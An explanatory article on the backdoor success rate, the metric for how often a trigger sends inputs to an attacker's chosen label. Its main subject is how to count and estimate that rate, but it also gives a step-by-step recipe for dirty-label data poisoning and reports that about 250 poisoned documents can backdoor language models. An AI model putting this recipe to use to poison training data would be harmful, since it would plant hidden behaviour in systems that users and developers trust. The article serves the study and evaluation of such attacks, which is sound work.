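# Backdoor success rate: measuring how often a trigger sends inputs to the attacker's label

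## How a backdoor is planted in a classifier

A backdoor attack makes a machine-learning model return an answer the attacker chose in advance when an input carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The model works normally on ordinary inputs. The backdoor success rate is the probability that the model assigns the attacker's label to an input from any other class once the trigger is added. The name comes from Manoj and Blum's *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021), a mostly theoretical paper with a small set of experiments. Most other papers call the same quantity the attack success rate.

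*SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, lists malicious code, direct changes to the model's weights, and data poisoning as ways to plant a backdoor. In data poisoning, the attacker slips doctored examples into the training data and doesn't need access to the training code or the finished model.

### Classification and clean error

In supervised classification, a model learns to label inputs from a training set of labeled examples, such as emails marked "spam" or "not spam", or pictures of handwritten digits marked with the correct digit. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that its predictions match these labels as closely as possible. The result is a classifier $h$, a function that takes any input $x$ and returns a label $h(x)$.

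A flexible model can do well on its training set by memorising it, so practitioners count its mistakes on a separate test set. The clean error is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Many papers instead report clean accuracy, the share it gets right. The ordinary network used as a baseline in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) had a clean error of 0.5% on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9.

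### The attack, step by step

Manoj and Blum illustrate the attack with a spam filter. The attacker takes typical spam emails, adds a watermark that nobody will notice, such as an invisible pixel or a special character, and labels the emails "not spam". A filter trained on them learns to associate the watermark with "not spam". The attacker can then get most spam past the filter by adding the same watermark. The filter classifies emails without the watermark as usual, so the user has no reason to suspect anything.

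The general recipe is short:

1. Choose a target label $t$, the label that triggered inputs should receive. In the spam example it is "not spam".
2. Choose a trigger and stamp it on some non-target inputs, that is, inputs whose true label is not $t$.
3. Relabel the stamped inputs as $t$ and put them in the training set.
4. Let the victim train a model on the result.
5. At test time, stamp the same trigger on any input that should come out as $t$.

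Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested a very simple version. They took 8,000 training images from MNIST, picked a random subset of the images that did not show a 0, put a white 3-by-3 square in the bottom-right corner of each, and changed the labels to 0. They repeated this on Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images in the same format, and trained three simple kinds of classifier on each poisoned set. With 5%, 10% or 20% of the training data poisoned, the classifiers labeled between 96.67% and 100% of triggered test images from other classes as class 0.

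The attack depends mainly on the relabelling in step 3. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) stamped only images that already belonged to the target class and kept their correct labels. The attack mostly failed. Even at 25% poisoning, only one class exceeded a 50% success rate. If a model can already recognise a bird from its shape, training does little to make it rely on a pattern in the corner. When the stamped image shows a truck but is labelled "bird", the pattern is the only feature that easily predicts the label.

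Wrong labels can expose the attack, because a person who looks at the poisoned examples can see that they are mislabelled. Turner and colleagues hid 100 poisoned images among 50,000 and scored every image with a classifier trained on 1,024 trusted examples. When they inspected the roughly 300 images whose labels fitted worst, they found about 20 of the poisoned ones. Their own attack avoids wrong labels by slightly distorting images of the target class before adding the trigger, so that the model has difficulty recognising them without it. Researchers call this a "clean-label" attack and the ordinary kind "dirty-label". Manoj and Blum study dirty-label attacks.

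The poisoning fraction, $\alpha$, is the share of training examples that are poisoned. Papers do not all calculate it the same way. Khan and Abusager altered images in place, so altering 10% of the images makes 10% of the training set poisoned. Gu and colleagues kept the originals and added stamped copies, so adding copies equal to 10% of the original set makes only about 9% of the enlarged set poisoned. Manoj and Blum define $\alpha$ as a share of the final set. If all 60,000 clean MNIST training images are kept, an $\alpha$ of 0.05 requires adding roughly 3,160 poisoned ones.

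A backdoor can succeed even when poisoned examples make up a tiny fraction of the training data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added around 50 poisoned photographs to a face-recognition training set of some 600,000 and got a success rate above 90%, with an attacker who knew neither the model nor the rest of the training data. In the settings Manoj and Blum analyse theoretically, the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs does not grow with the amount of clean data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found something similar in language models. In their experiments, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250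 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. Their backdoor made the model produce gibberish rather than assign a wrong class, so the parallel with classifiers is loose.

### The threat model

A threat model describes what the attacker knows, can do and wants. Manoj and Blum define theirs for two classes, though their experiments use all ten MNIST digits. They assume a true labeler $h^*$, a function that gives every input its correct label. The learner searches a class of functions $\mathcal{H}$ for one that makes as few errors as possible on the training set. They also assume that $h^*$ is in $\mathcal{H}$, so the learner can reasonably expect low error.

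The attacker alters inputs with a patch function, a rule that changes an input without changing its true label:

$$h^*(\text{patch}(x)) = h^*(x).$$

The patch must leave the input's true label unchanged, because otherwise the definition would count correct answers as successful attacks. If a patch redrew a 7 into a 0, the classifier would be right to answer 0. Adding an invisible pixel to a spam email meets the condition, since the email is still spam. Manoj and Blum also define a looser version, in which the patch may change the true label of a small share of inputs, but in their main results that share is zero.

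A trigger can be a physical sticker. Gu and colleagues put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, also includes triggers that an attacker blends faintly into the whole image, triggers that change the image's frequency components, and attacks in which a separate program generates a new trigger for each input.

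The patch class $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of patch functions the adversary can use, always including the one that leaves the input unchanged. In Manoj and Blum's MNIST experiments, a patch may change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the trigger is an "X" in the top-left corner that stays within that limit. The trigger is therefore a single member of $\mathcal{F}$, which the attacker must choose before training because the poisoned examples contain it. An adversary who attacks a finished model can choose a different member for every input. Robust loss measures the damage this adversary can do, as the share of inputs that the model misclassifies under at least one member of $\mathcal{F}$.

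Manoj and Blum assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the data, the true labeler and the patch class. The learner sees only samples, and knows the patch class but not which member of it the attacker chose. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that real attackers need far less knowledge. Manoj and Blum prove this for one case, showing that with a linear classifier and enough unused dimensions in the data, a random direction works as a trigger with high probability. The attacker does need access at two different times, to control some of the training data and later the test inputs. The taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists these as separate capabilities.

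The attacker has two aims:

- The trained classifier should behave normally on clean data.
- It should give the target label to triggered non-target inputs with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the failure rate the attacker will tolerate.

In the formal statement, the attacker picks a trigger and a number $m$, draws $m$ random non-target inputs, adds the trigger to them and labels them $t$. The second aim must then hold with high probability however much clean data the learner collects. Manoj and Blum also require that some function in $\mathcal{H}$ fit the clean and poisoned examples together without error, so training error doesn't reveal the attack either.

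### Why clean error misses the backdoor

Clean error is the average error on inputs without the trigger. Two classifiers that agree on all of these inputs but disagree on every triggered one therefore have the same clean error on any clean test set, and collecting more clean data does not help tell them apart. Gu and colleagues checked that the corner where they put the trigger is dark in every ordinary MNIST image, so no clean image contained the trigger.

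Manoj and Blum used ordinary training with digit 0 as the target. Without poisoning, their network had a clean error of 0.01 and a backdoor success rate of 0.00. With $\alpha$ at 0.05, the clean error was still 0.01 and the success rate was 1.00. Gu and colleagues ran the attack for all 90 ordered pairs of a source digit and a target digit. Clean error rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell slightly, and the networks missed the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images.

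Khan and Abusager's experiment includes a useful contrast. Besides the backdoor, they tried label flipping, a cruder attack that gives random training examples random wrong labels with no trigger. These are their MNIST results with 20% of the training set poisoned:

| Classifier | Accuracy lost to label flipping | Accuracy lost to the backdoor | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.0705 | 0.0025 | 0.9884 |
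| Linear support vector machine | 0.0495 | 0.0115 | 0.9956 |
| Random forest | 0.0075 | 0.0050 | 1.0000 |

Label flipping lowers the clean accuracy of the two linear models enough for an ordinary test to detect, while the backdoor lowers it much less. Neither attack has much effect on the random forest's clean accuracy, but of the three models, the backdoor works best on it. The backdoor can still reduce clean accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST at 20% poisoning, the support vector machine's accuracy fell by 0.0330. A defender with an unpoisoned model for comparison might notice that, but most victims have no such model, and a drop of three points has many possible causes. Detecting the backdoor requires testing the classifier on inputs that carry the trigger, as measuring the backdoor success rate does.

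### Spare capacity

A model can classify ordinary inputs correctly and still respond to a trigger when the ordinary data leave part of the model undetermined. Suppose each input has three features, the first two between 0 and 1 and the third always 0 in ordinary data, and the true label is plus when $x_1 > x_2$ and minus when $x_1 < x_2$. A classifier that returns the sign of $x_1 - x_2 + c\,x_3$ makes no errors on ordinary data whatever the value of $c$. If the attacker's patch sets $x_3$ to 1 and the poisoned examples push $c$ up to 2, the classifier labels every patched input plus. Manoj and Blum measure this kind of freedom by memorization capacity, which is the largest number of separate sets of inputs, outside the ordinary data, to which functions in $\mathcal{H}$ can give any combination of labels while still agreeing with the true labeler on ordinary data. They prove that a backdoor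 attack exists, in their sense, if this capacity is at least 1 when they count only sets that patches can produce from non-target inputs, and that no attack can succeed if it is zero. The capacity is zero for certain linear classifiers on data that completely fill a convex region, but large neural networks presumably have more than enough. Gu and colleagues had already explained the idea for neural networks by imagining a second network that only detects the trigger and overrides the first when it is present, then combining the two into a single set of weights. In some of their backdoored MNIST networks, they found first-layer filters that seemed to do nothing except detect the trigger.

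### PGD and adversarial training

In their experiments, Manoj and Blum use two tools from research on adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly to make a classifier err. They use the versions of both tools from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for such a change step by step. Each step computes how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's loss, which measures how badly the prediction fits the correct label. It then moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss and brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the allowed range. Manoj and Blum run 40 steps of size 0.01 with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, and restart the search 10 times.

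Adversarial training runs that search during training. For each batch of images, the algorithm uses PGD to find altered versions that the current model handles badly, keeps their training-set labels, and updates the model on them. The model's predictions then tend to stay the same under any small change, including a faint "X" in the corner, even though nobody told the algorithm to look for that mark. Accuracy on clean images usually drops somewhat.

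## Which inputs and outcomes the success rate counts

For a trained classifier $h$, a target label $t$ and a trigger written as $\text{patch}$, the backdoor success rate is

$$\text{BSR} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,h(\text{patch}(x)) = t \mid y \neq t\,\right].$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true label, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of ordinary data. A tester estimates the rate by adding the trigger to test inputs from every class except $t$ and computing the fraction that the classifier labels $t$. This estimate has some sampling error.

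The classifier in this formula is fixed, so only the input is random. A rate of 0.95 means that the trigger works on 95% of non-target inputs, not that the attack works in 95% of training runs. Manoj and Blum set a required success rate and separately allow a small probability $\delta$ that an unlucky draw of clean training data produces a classifier that falls short of it.

A success rate also applies to a fixed trigger at a fixed strength. Chen and colleagues blended a random noise pattern into 115 poisoned face photographs at a ratio of 20%. The trained model gave the target label to 53.74% of test photographs with the same blend and to 97.43% of those with a 50% blend. The 97.43% is the success rate for a stronger trigger than the one used for poisoning. An attacker may well prefer the stronger trigger if nobody looks at the test inputs. Turner and colleagues, who also poisoned with faint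 triggers, tested the full-strength version as well.

The condition $y \neq t$ refers to the true label. If the target is 0 and the classifier already mistakes a 7 for a 0 without the trigger, that 7 is still included and will probably count as a success.

Finally, only the output $t$ counts as a success. A triggered 7 classified as a 3 is an error, but it is not a success unless $t$ is 3. With two classes, every error on a non-target input is a success, because $t$ is the only wrong label. In Manoj and Blum's work, the distinction therefore matters only in the ten-digit experiments.

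### How the definition developed

Gu and colleagues reported the error rate on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, so a low error meant that the attack worked. The success rate is one minus that error. Each test of their single-target attacks used images from one source class, such as triggered 1s that the attacker wanted labelled as 5s, so images from the target class were not counted. Their traffic-sign tests also left out the target class. The backdoored detectors labelled 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the trigger was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower.

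BadNets also tests an "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger makes the model label each digit as the next one up. Every class has its own wrong label, so there is no single target class to leave out of the success rate. The average error against the attacker's labels was 0.56%, a success rate of 99.44%.

Chen and colleagues defined the "attack success rate" as the probability that the model gives the target label to an input carrying the trigger, whatever the input's true label. Because face-recognition systems often reject uncertain matches, they counted an attempt as a success only if the model gave the target label a probability above 0.85. For the blended patterns, they added the trigger to every photograph in the clean dataset, apparently including those of the target person. That person is one of 1,283 in the data and accounts for about 0.08% of the images, so the effect on the rate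 is negligible. When they tested wrong keys, meaning patterns other than the planted one, they counted only images of people other than the target, dropped the confidence threshold, and found a rate of 0%.

Turner and colleagues wrote the condition into the formula. Their attack success rate is the backdoor success rate in different notation, with the probability conditioned on $y \neq y_{\text{target}}$. Manoj and Blum have the same quantity in their Problem 2, the formal statement of the attacker's goal:

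$$\Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}\mid h^*(x)\neq t}\left[\,\hat{h}(\text{patch}(x)) = t\,\right] \geq 1 - \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}.$$

The hat marks the trained classifier, and $h^*(x)$ is the true label. The paper also calls this rate an attack success rate and lists it as "Backdoor Success Rate" in its results tables.

Their Appendix B gives the definition twice, next to those results, and each formula lacks a symbol. The description of the experiment has $\Pr[\hat{h}(x) = t]$, which omits the patch and, read literally, measures how often the classifier assigns $t$ to clean non-target images. The caption of the main results table has $\Pr[\text{patch}(x) = t]$, which omits the classifier and so compares an image with a label. Both are evidently slips. Without the patch, a network that gets so few clean images wrong could not have reached the reported rate of 1.00. The definition to use is the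 one in Problem 2.

### Why target-class inputs stay out

Suppose the target label is 0 and a tester adds the trigger to a picture of a 0. If the classifier answers 0, the tester cannot tell whether the trigger had any effect, because a classifier without a backdoor would also give that correct answer.

Including images that already belong to the target class inflates a clean model's success rate. If the target label is 0 and the ten digits are equally common, a good classifier that ignores the trigger labels nearly all the triggered 0s as 0 and almost none of the other digits as 0. Its success rate is about 0.10 over all ten classes and about 0 over the nine non-target classes.

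In general, let $\pi$ be the share of test inputs that belong to the target class, and let $r$ be the share of those that the classifier still labels $t$ with the trigger on. The rate over all inputs is then a mixture:

$$\text{rate over all inputs} = (1-\pi)\,\text{BSR} + \pi r.$$

With ten balanced classes, a backdoor success rate of 0.05 and $r = 0.98$, this gives

$$0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.98 = 0.045 + 0.098 = 0.143.$$

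The mixed figure is almost three times the true one, and about two-thirds of it comes from correct answers.

Including the target class distorts the success rate by $\pi(r - \text{BSR})$. This distortion is zero when the backdoor works on every input and largest when it hardly works. It therefore barely affects the score of a strong attack but can greatly affect the score of a defence, whose best possible value becomes 0.10 instead of 0. The distortion also depends on the number of classes, and with two balanced classes a clean model scores about 0.50.

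A reader who knows $\pi$ and $r$ can recover the backdoor success rate by subtracting $\pi r$ from the published rate and dividing the result by $1-\pi$. If a paper doesn't report $r$, the reader can only calculate a range. For ten balanced classes, a published rate of 0.10 could mean a backdoor success rate anywhere from 0 to 0.11, although it will usually be near 0 if the model has good clean accuracy.

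Published definitions often do not specify whether the success rate counts inputs that already belong to the target class. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines the attack success rate as the fraction of triggered test inputs that the model classifies as the target, and the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* defines it similarly. *CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) divides successful attacks by total attacks, without defining an attack. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives a similarly loose one-sentence definition, but then specifies a test set containing only texts whose original label is not the target.

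Even an explicit formula may not match the numbers. Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, compared ordinary neural networks with models that pass a network's output through fixed logical rules. In one task, the model sees a handwritten digit, receives a second digit as a plain number, and has to return their product. One of the attacks, with a trigger hidden in the image's frequency components, failed to plant a working backdoor in this task. Yet its reported success rates against the ordinary network are not all close to zero:

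| Target product | Reported success rate | Share of the 100 digit pairs with that product |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.190 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 24 | 0.038 | 0.04 |
| 81 | 0.010 | 0.01 |

The reported rates match the frequency of the target almost exactly, assuming that all digit pairs are about equally common. The same is true of their addition task, where the rates for the sums 0, 9 and 13 are 0.010, 0.102 and 0.059, and the shares of digit pairs with those sums are 0.01, 0.10 and 0.06. A model that ignored the trigger would produce these scores if the target class were still in the test set. It would score close to 0 under the formula that Corallo and colleagues print, which excludes the target class. The simplest explanation, though not proven, is that their evaluation left the target class in. If it did, some of their low scores are ambiguous. For example,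 the logic-based model scored 0.098 on addition with target 9 under a different attack, which could mean a weak backdoor or none.

### Other ways to count

Papers from 2026 use "attack success rate", or a similar name, for several other counts. An invented example shows how much these counts can differ.

A test set has 100 images of each digit, and the target label is 0. Without the trigger, the classifier gets 860 of the 900 non-target images right. With the trigger, it labels 540 of the 900 as 0, including 95 of the 100 sevens, and gives another 90 some other wrong label. It had classified 505 of those 540 correctly without the trigger. It also labels 98 of the 100 triggered zeros as 0. A clean model labels 45 of the same 900 triggered non-target images as 0.

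| What the tester counts | Successes | Images | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label 0, all non-target images (the backdoor success rate) | 540 | 900 | 0.600 |
| Label 0, all images including zeros | 638 | 1,000 | 0.638 |
| Label 0, non-target images classified correctly before triggering | 505 | 860 | 0.587 |
| Label 0, sevens only | 95 | 100 | 0.950 |
| Any wrong label, all non-target images | 630 | 900 | 0.700 |
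| Label 0 from the clean model, all non-target images | 45 | 900 | 0.050 |

*Low-ASR Backdoors* (Riaz and Yu, 2026) and *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026) measure the success rate over all inputs from classes other than the target. This rate estimates how often the trigger works on such inputs when they haven't been selected for being easy. Because it averages over source classes, weighted by how common each one is, it can hide large differences between them.

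Corallo and colleagues count **only inputs classified correctly before triggering**, to leave out errors unrelated to the backdoor. Their rate measures how often the trigger turns a correct answer into the attacker's label. It can differ from the backdoor success rate by at most the classifier's error rate on clean non-target inputs, which is 40 in 900 in the example. The choice hardly matters for an accurate digit classifier, but it can matter a good deal for a difficult medical task, where the classifier may get a quarter of clean images wrong. It also makes the test set depend on the model. If a defence lowers clean accuracy, the tester scores the defended and undefended models on different images, and part of any change in the score may come from that difference.

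Some papers measure the success rate on a single source class at a time. Gu and colleagues did this early on with pairs of digits, and Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) do it in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*. This suits an attacker with a specific aim, such as getting stop signs read as speed-limit signs. The result is a poor guide to the other classes, because some attackers deliberately build backdoors that respond to the trigger only on inputs from one class. With ten balanced classes, such a backdoor could score 1.00 on its source class and 0 on the other eight non-target classes, for an overall backdoor success rate of 0.11.

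In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants the model to be wrong, so any wrong label counts as a success. *BadBone* (2026), a paper on backdoors in pretrained image models, calls this measure the misclassification rate and reserves "attack success rate" for targeted attacks. Corallo and colleagues use "attack success rate" for both, and in the untargeted case they count any initially correct prediction that becomes wrong. When both measures count any wrong label or the target label on the same inputs, and those inputs' true label isn't the target, the any-wrong-label rate is at least as high as the targeted rate because every targeted success is also an error.

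Corallo and colleagues train their untargeted backdoors by assigning each class a particular wrong label, much as Gu and colleagues did in their all-to-all attack, but the two groups count success differently. If the attacker's label for a triggered 3 is 4 and the model outputs 7, Corallo and colleagues count a success, while Gu and colleagues count a failure.

### Comparison with a clean model

Whichever way successes are counted, a backdoored model's score alone doesn't show how much of it is due to the backdoor. A trigger can cover something important in the image, or happen to push the image towards the target class, and an unpoisoned model will then make some of the same mistakes. Evaluators can account for this by running an unpoisoned model on the same triggered inputs and reporting both scores.

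Comparing a backdoored network with an honestly trained one goes back to Gu and colleagues, who defined the attacker's goal as making the two give different answers on triggered inputs. They made this comparison for an attack that trains a detector to give triggered traffic signs a random wrong label. The backdoored detector correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with a yellow square, while the clean detector correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the same square and 90.0% of signs without it. The square alone therefore lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and the backdoor accounts for nearly all the rest of the drop.

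In Manoj and Blum's experiments, the unpoisoned network is the baseline. Its success rate of 0.00 shows that the faint "X" doesn't send inputs to the attacker's label unless the network has been poisoned.

The baseline matters far more in Eggen and colleagues' experiments. They plant the backdoor by editing a trained model's weights, along a direction that the model already uses to separate the source class from the target class. Only afterwards do they compute a trigger, by searching for a small change to the image that moves it in that direction. Such a trigger also works as an adversarial perturbation, and can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. These are some of their results for two kinds of network, ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT):

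| Network | Source class → target class | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| ResNet18 | Basophil → eosinophil (blood cells) | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| ResNet18 | Deer → horse | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| ViT | Car → truck | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| ViT | Adipose tissue → background | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

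The backdoored model scored higher than the clean model in all 16 tested combinations of network and class pair. But in 9 of the 16, the clean model also gave the target label to more than half of the triggered inputs. For cars and trucks, the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. The last row has the highest backdoored score in the table, but the edited weights added almost nothing to the effect the trigger already had on the clean model.

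The raw rate is the right figure for estimating how much harm an attacker can do with the trigger, since a misread tissue sample does the same harm whatever caused the error. Showing that poisoning or tampering changed the model requires the difference between that rate and the rate for a clean model trained on the same task.

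## Estimating the success rate from a test set

To estimate the backdoor success rate of a trained classifier, a tester needs the trigger, the target label $t$ and some test inputs with reliable labels. The procedure is:

1. Take held-out inputs, meaning inputs that nobody used to train the classifier, design the trigger or tune a defence.
2. Drop every input whose true label is $t$, and call the number that remain $n$.
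3. Apply the trigger to each remaining input exactly as the attack specifies: the same position, size and strength, with pixel values clipped to the valid range.
4. Run the classifier on the triggered inputs and count the outputs equal to $t$. Call this count $k$.
5. Divide to get the estimate $\hat{p} = k/n$.

Clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 255 matters most for faint triggers. Turner and colleagues use a small pattern that adds a fixed amount, as small as 16, to some pixels and subtracts it from others. With clipping, a pixel at 250 can rise only to 255. A tester who skips clipping gives the classifier pixel values that no image file can hold, and so measures the success rate of a trigger that no attacker could use.

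Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) followed this procedure closely in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. They set aside 5% of each dataset for testing, left out the target class and put the trigger on every remaining image. One dataset has only 4,242 flower photographs in five classes, so each test on it used roughly 170 images. With so few images, chance alone can move the estimate by several percentage points.

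### Sampling error

Let $p$ be the classifier's true success rate. If the tester draws the non-target inputs independently, each one is a success with probability $p$, and the variance of that single outcome is $p(1-p)$. Averaging $n$ of them divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the estimate is

$$\text{SE}(\hat{p}) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a true rate of 0.82, the standard error is about 0.029 with 170 images and 0.012 with 1,000.

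This formula depends on $p$, which the tester doesn't know. Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit that holds for every $p$ and every $n$:

$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat{p} - p| \geq \varepsilon\,\right] \leq 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the half-width of a confidence interval:

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

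Manoj and Blum use this inequality for the robust loss that they compute on 5,000 randomly chosen training images. At 99% confidence the half-width is 0.023, which they give as roughly 0.02. The same formula works for the success rate. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, of which 980 show a 0, so a target label of 0 leaves 9,020. With $\delta = 0.01$,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln 200}{2 \times 9{,}020}} = \sqrt{\frac{5.298}{18{,}040}} \approx 0.017.$$

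The half-width shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many images.

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst case, a true rate near 0.5, where single outcomes vary most. Most backdoor success rates are close to 0 or 1, and there it is much too cautious. An exact binomial interval does better because it uses the actual distribution of $k$. At 99% confidence, its upper end is the largest $p$ for which $k$ or fewer successes would still have a probability of at least 0.005. Its lower end is the smallest $p$ for which $k$ or more successes would have at least that probability. Standard statistical software calculates both. For 9,020 images, the two methods give these 99% intervals:

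| Successes | Estimate | Hoeffding interval | Exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.017 | 0 to 0.0006 |
| 451 | 0.05 | 0.033 to 0.067 | 0.044 to 0.056 |
| 4,510 | 0.50 | 0.483 to 0.517 | 0.486 to 0.514 |
| 9,020 | 1 | 0.983 to 1 | 0.9994 to 1 |

Near 0.5 the choice hardly matters. At zero successes the Hoeffding interval is almost thirty times as wide.

### Zero successes

A defence may bring the count down to zero. This doesn't show that the true rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate can plausibly be. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no successes in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 0.05:

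$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Zero successes in 100 trials are therefore consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 9,020 with a rate of up to about 0.033%. By symmetry, if a trigger works on all $n$ test inputs, the lower limit on its success rate is about $1 - 3/n$.

A published rate of 0.00 may not mean zero successes, because anything from 0 to 45 successes in 9,020 rounds to 0.00. With 45 successes, the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.0064, about 19 times the limit for zero successes. Manoj and Blum report a rate of 0.05 for one of their adversarially trained networks. The unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.045 to 0.055, a range almost as wide as the exact 99% interval in the table. Publishing $k$ and $n$ avoids this rounding problem.

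All these intervals assume that the test inputs are independent, which isn't always true. Truong and colleagues blended some triggers over the whole image at varying opacity. At full opacity the trigger replaces the image, so every triggered input is identical and the measured rate can only be 0% or 100%. Such a test amounts to a single trial, however many images it uses. One of these tests, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave 0%. They attributed this partly to the identical inputs and partly to noise in training. Several frames from one video of the same traffic sign cause a milder version of the problem, since they contain less information than the same number of images of different signs.

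### One network and many training runs

The interval for a single network covers only the choice of test images. Training the same kind of network again on poisoned data can produce a different success rate, because the starting weights, the order of the training examples and often the choice of images to poison are random. Let $p_r$ be the true success rate of the network from run $r$, and let $\hat{p}_r$ be its estimate from $n$ images. The variance of the estimates across runs has two parts:

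$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{p}_r) = \operatorname{Var}(p_r) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p_r(1-p_r)\,]}{n}.$$

A larger test set reduces only the second part.

The variation between training runs can be far larger than the sampling error within a run. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) developed a backdoor attack in which the poisoned training images are slightly altered but never contain the trigger. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1% of the training images and repeated the whole process 24 times. The average success rate was 82.05%, with a standard error of 5.80 percentage points. Multiplying the standard error by $\sqrt{24}$ gives the standard deviation between runs, about 28 points. They measured success on one source class at a time, and the CIFAR-10 test set has 1,000 images of each class, so the sampling error within a run was only about 1.2 points. Sampling therefore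 accounts for about 0.2% of the variance between runs.

The 28 points reflect the combined variation from chance in training, the trigger and the class pair, because each run used a new random trigger and a new pair of source and target classes. Souri and colleagues say that success depends greatly on the class pair, partly because some classes contain large objects that dominate the image even with the trigger on it.

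The average can also misrepresent a typical run. For a similar version of the attack with one fixed trigger, which averaged 85.27%, Souri and colleagues report that most trials exceeded 95%, so a few runs must have scored much lower. For example, if 18 of 24 hypothetical runs scored 98% and the other 6 scored 34%, the mean would be 82% and the standard deviation 28 points, almost exactly as in the experiment, although no run would have scored anywhere near 82%. A normal approximation also fails here, because it would put the 95% range for one new run at about 22% to 142%.

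Large variation between runs also makes comparisons difficult. Souri and colleagues conclude from success rates of 85.27% and 82.05% that the choice of trigger doesn't affect the success rate. The difference is 3.2 points, but if the two sets of runs are independent and both have standard errors of nearly 6 points, its 95% margin is about 17 points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a substantial one. When they compared their attack with two older ones, they used the same random class pairs for all three, which removes one source of noise. The gap was also much larger, with averages of 80.47% for their attack and about 4% for each of the others.

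The success rate can also depend on the dataset, far more for some attacks than for others. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested ten attacks on four image datasets. With 5% poisoning, BadNets had a success rate of at least 99.97% on every dataset. The success rate of Adap-Patch, which is designed to make triggered images harder to tell apart from clean ones inside the network, ranged from 20.2% to 66.7%. A tester needs repeated runs on each dataset to find out how much of such a difference is due to chance.

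Repeated runs are especially useful near the point where an attack starts to work. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes backdoors in adapters, small sets of extra weights that customise a language model. In its first series, which used one seed, the success rate was 1.7% with 10 poisoned examples and 100% with 25. With only one seed, the researchers couldn't tell whether this was a sharp threshold or a gradual rise that varies widely between seeds, so they ran a finer series with several seeds. The unpoisoned model also scored 1.7%, while the model with 3 poisoned examples scored 0%. That difference probably means nothing, since 1.7% would be one success in a test set of 60, a size that fits the other published fractions.

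### Reporting the variation

For $R$ training runs with mean success rate $\bar{p}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% interval for the average rate is

$$\bar{p} \pm t_{0.975,\,R-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{R}},$$

where $t_{0.975,R-1}$ is a multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution that grows when there are few runs. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026), which concerns hidden instructions to language models rather than backdoors, uses this formula with three or four training seeds. With four runs the half-width is about 1.6 standard deviations, and with three it is about 2.5. For Sleeper Agent's 24 runs, the interval is about 70% to 94%. It describes the average over many possible runs, so a single new run can easily fall outside it.

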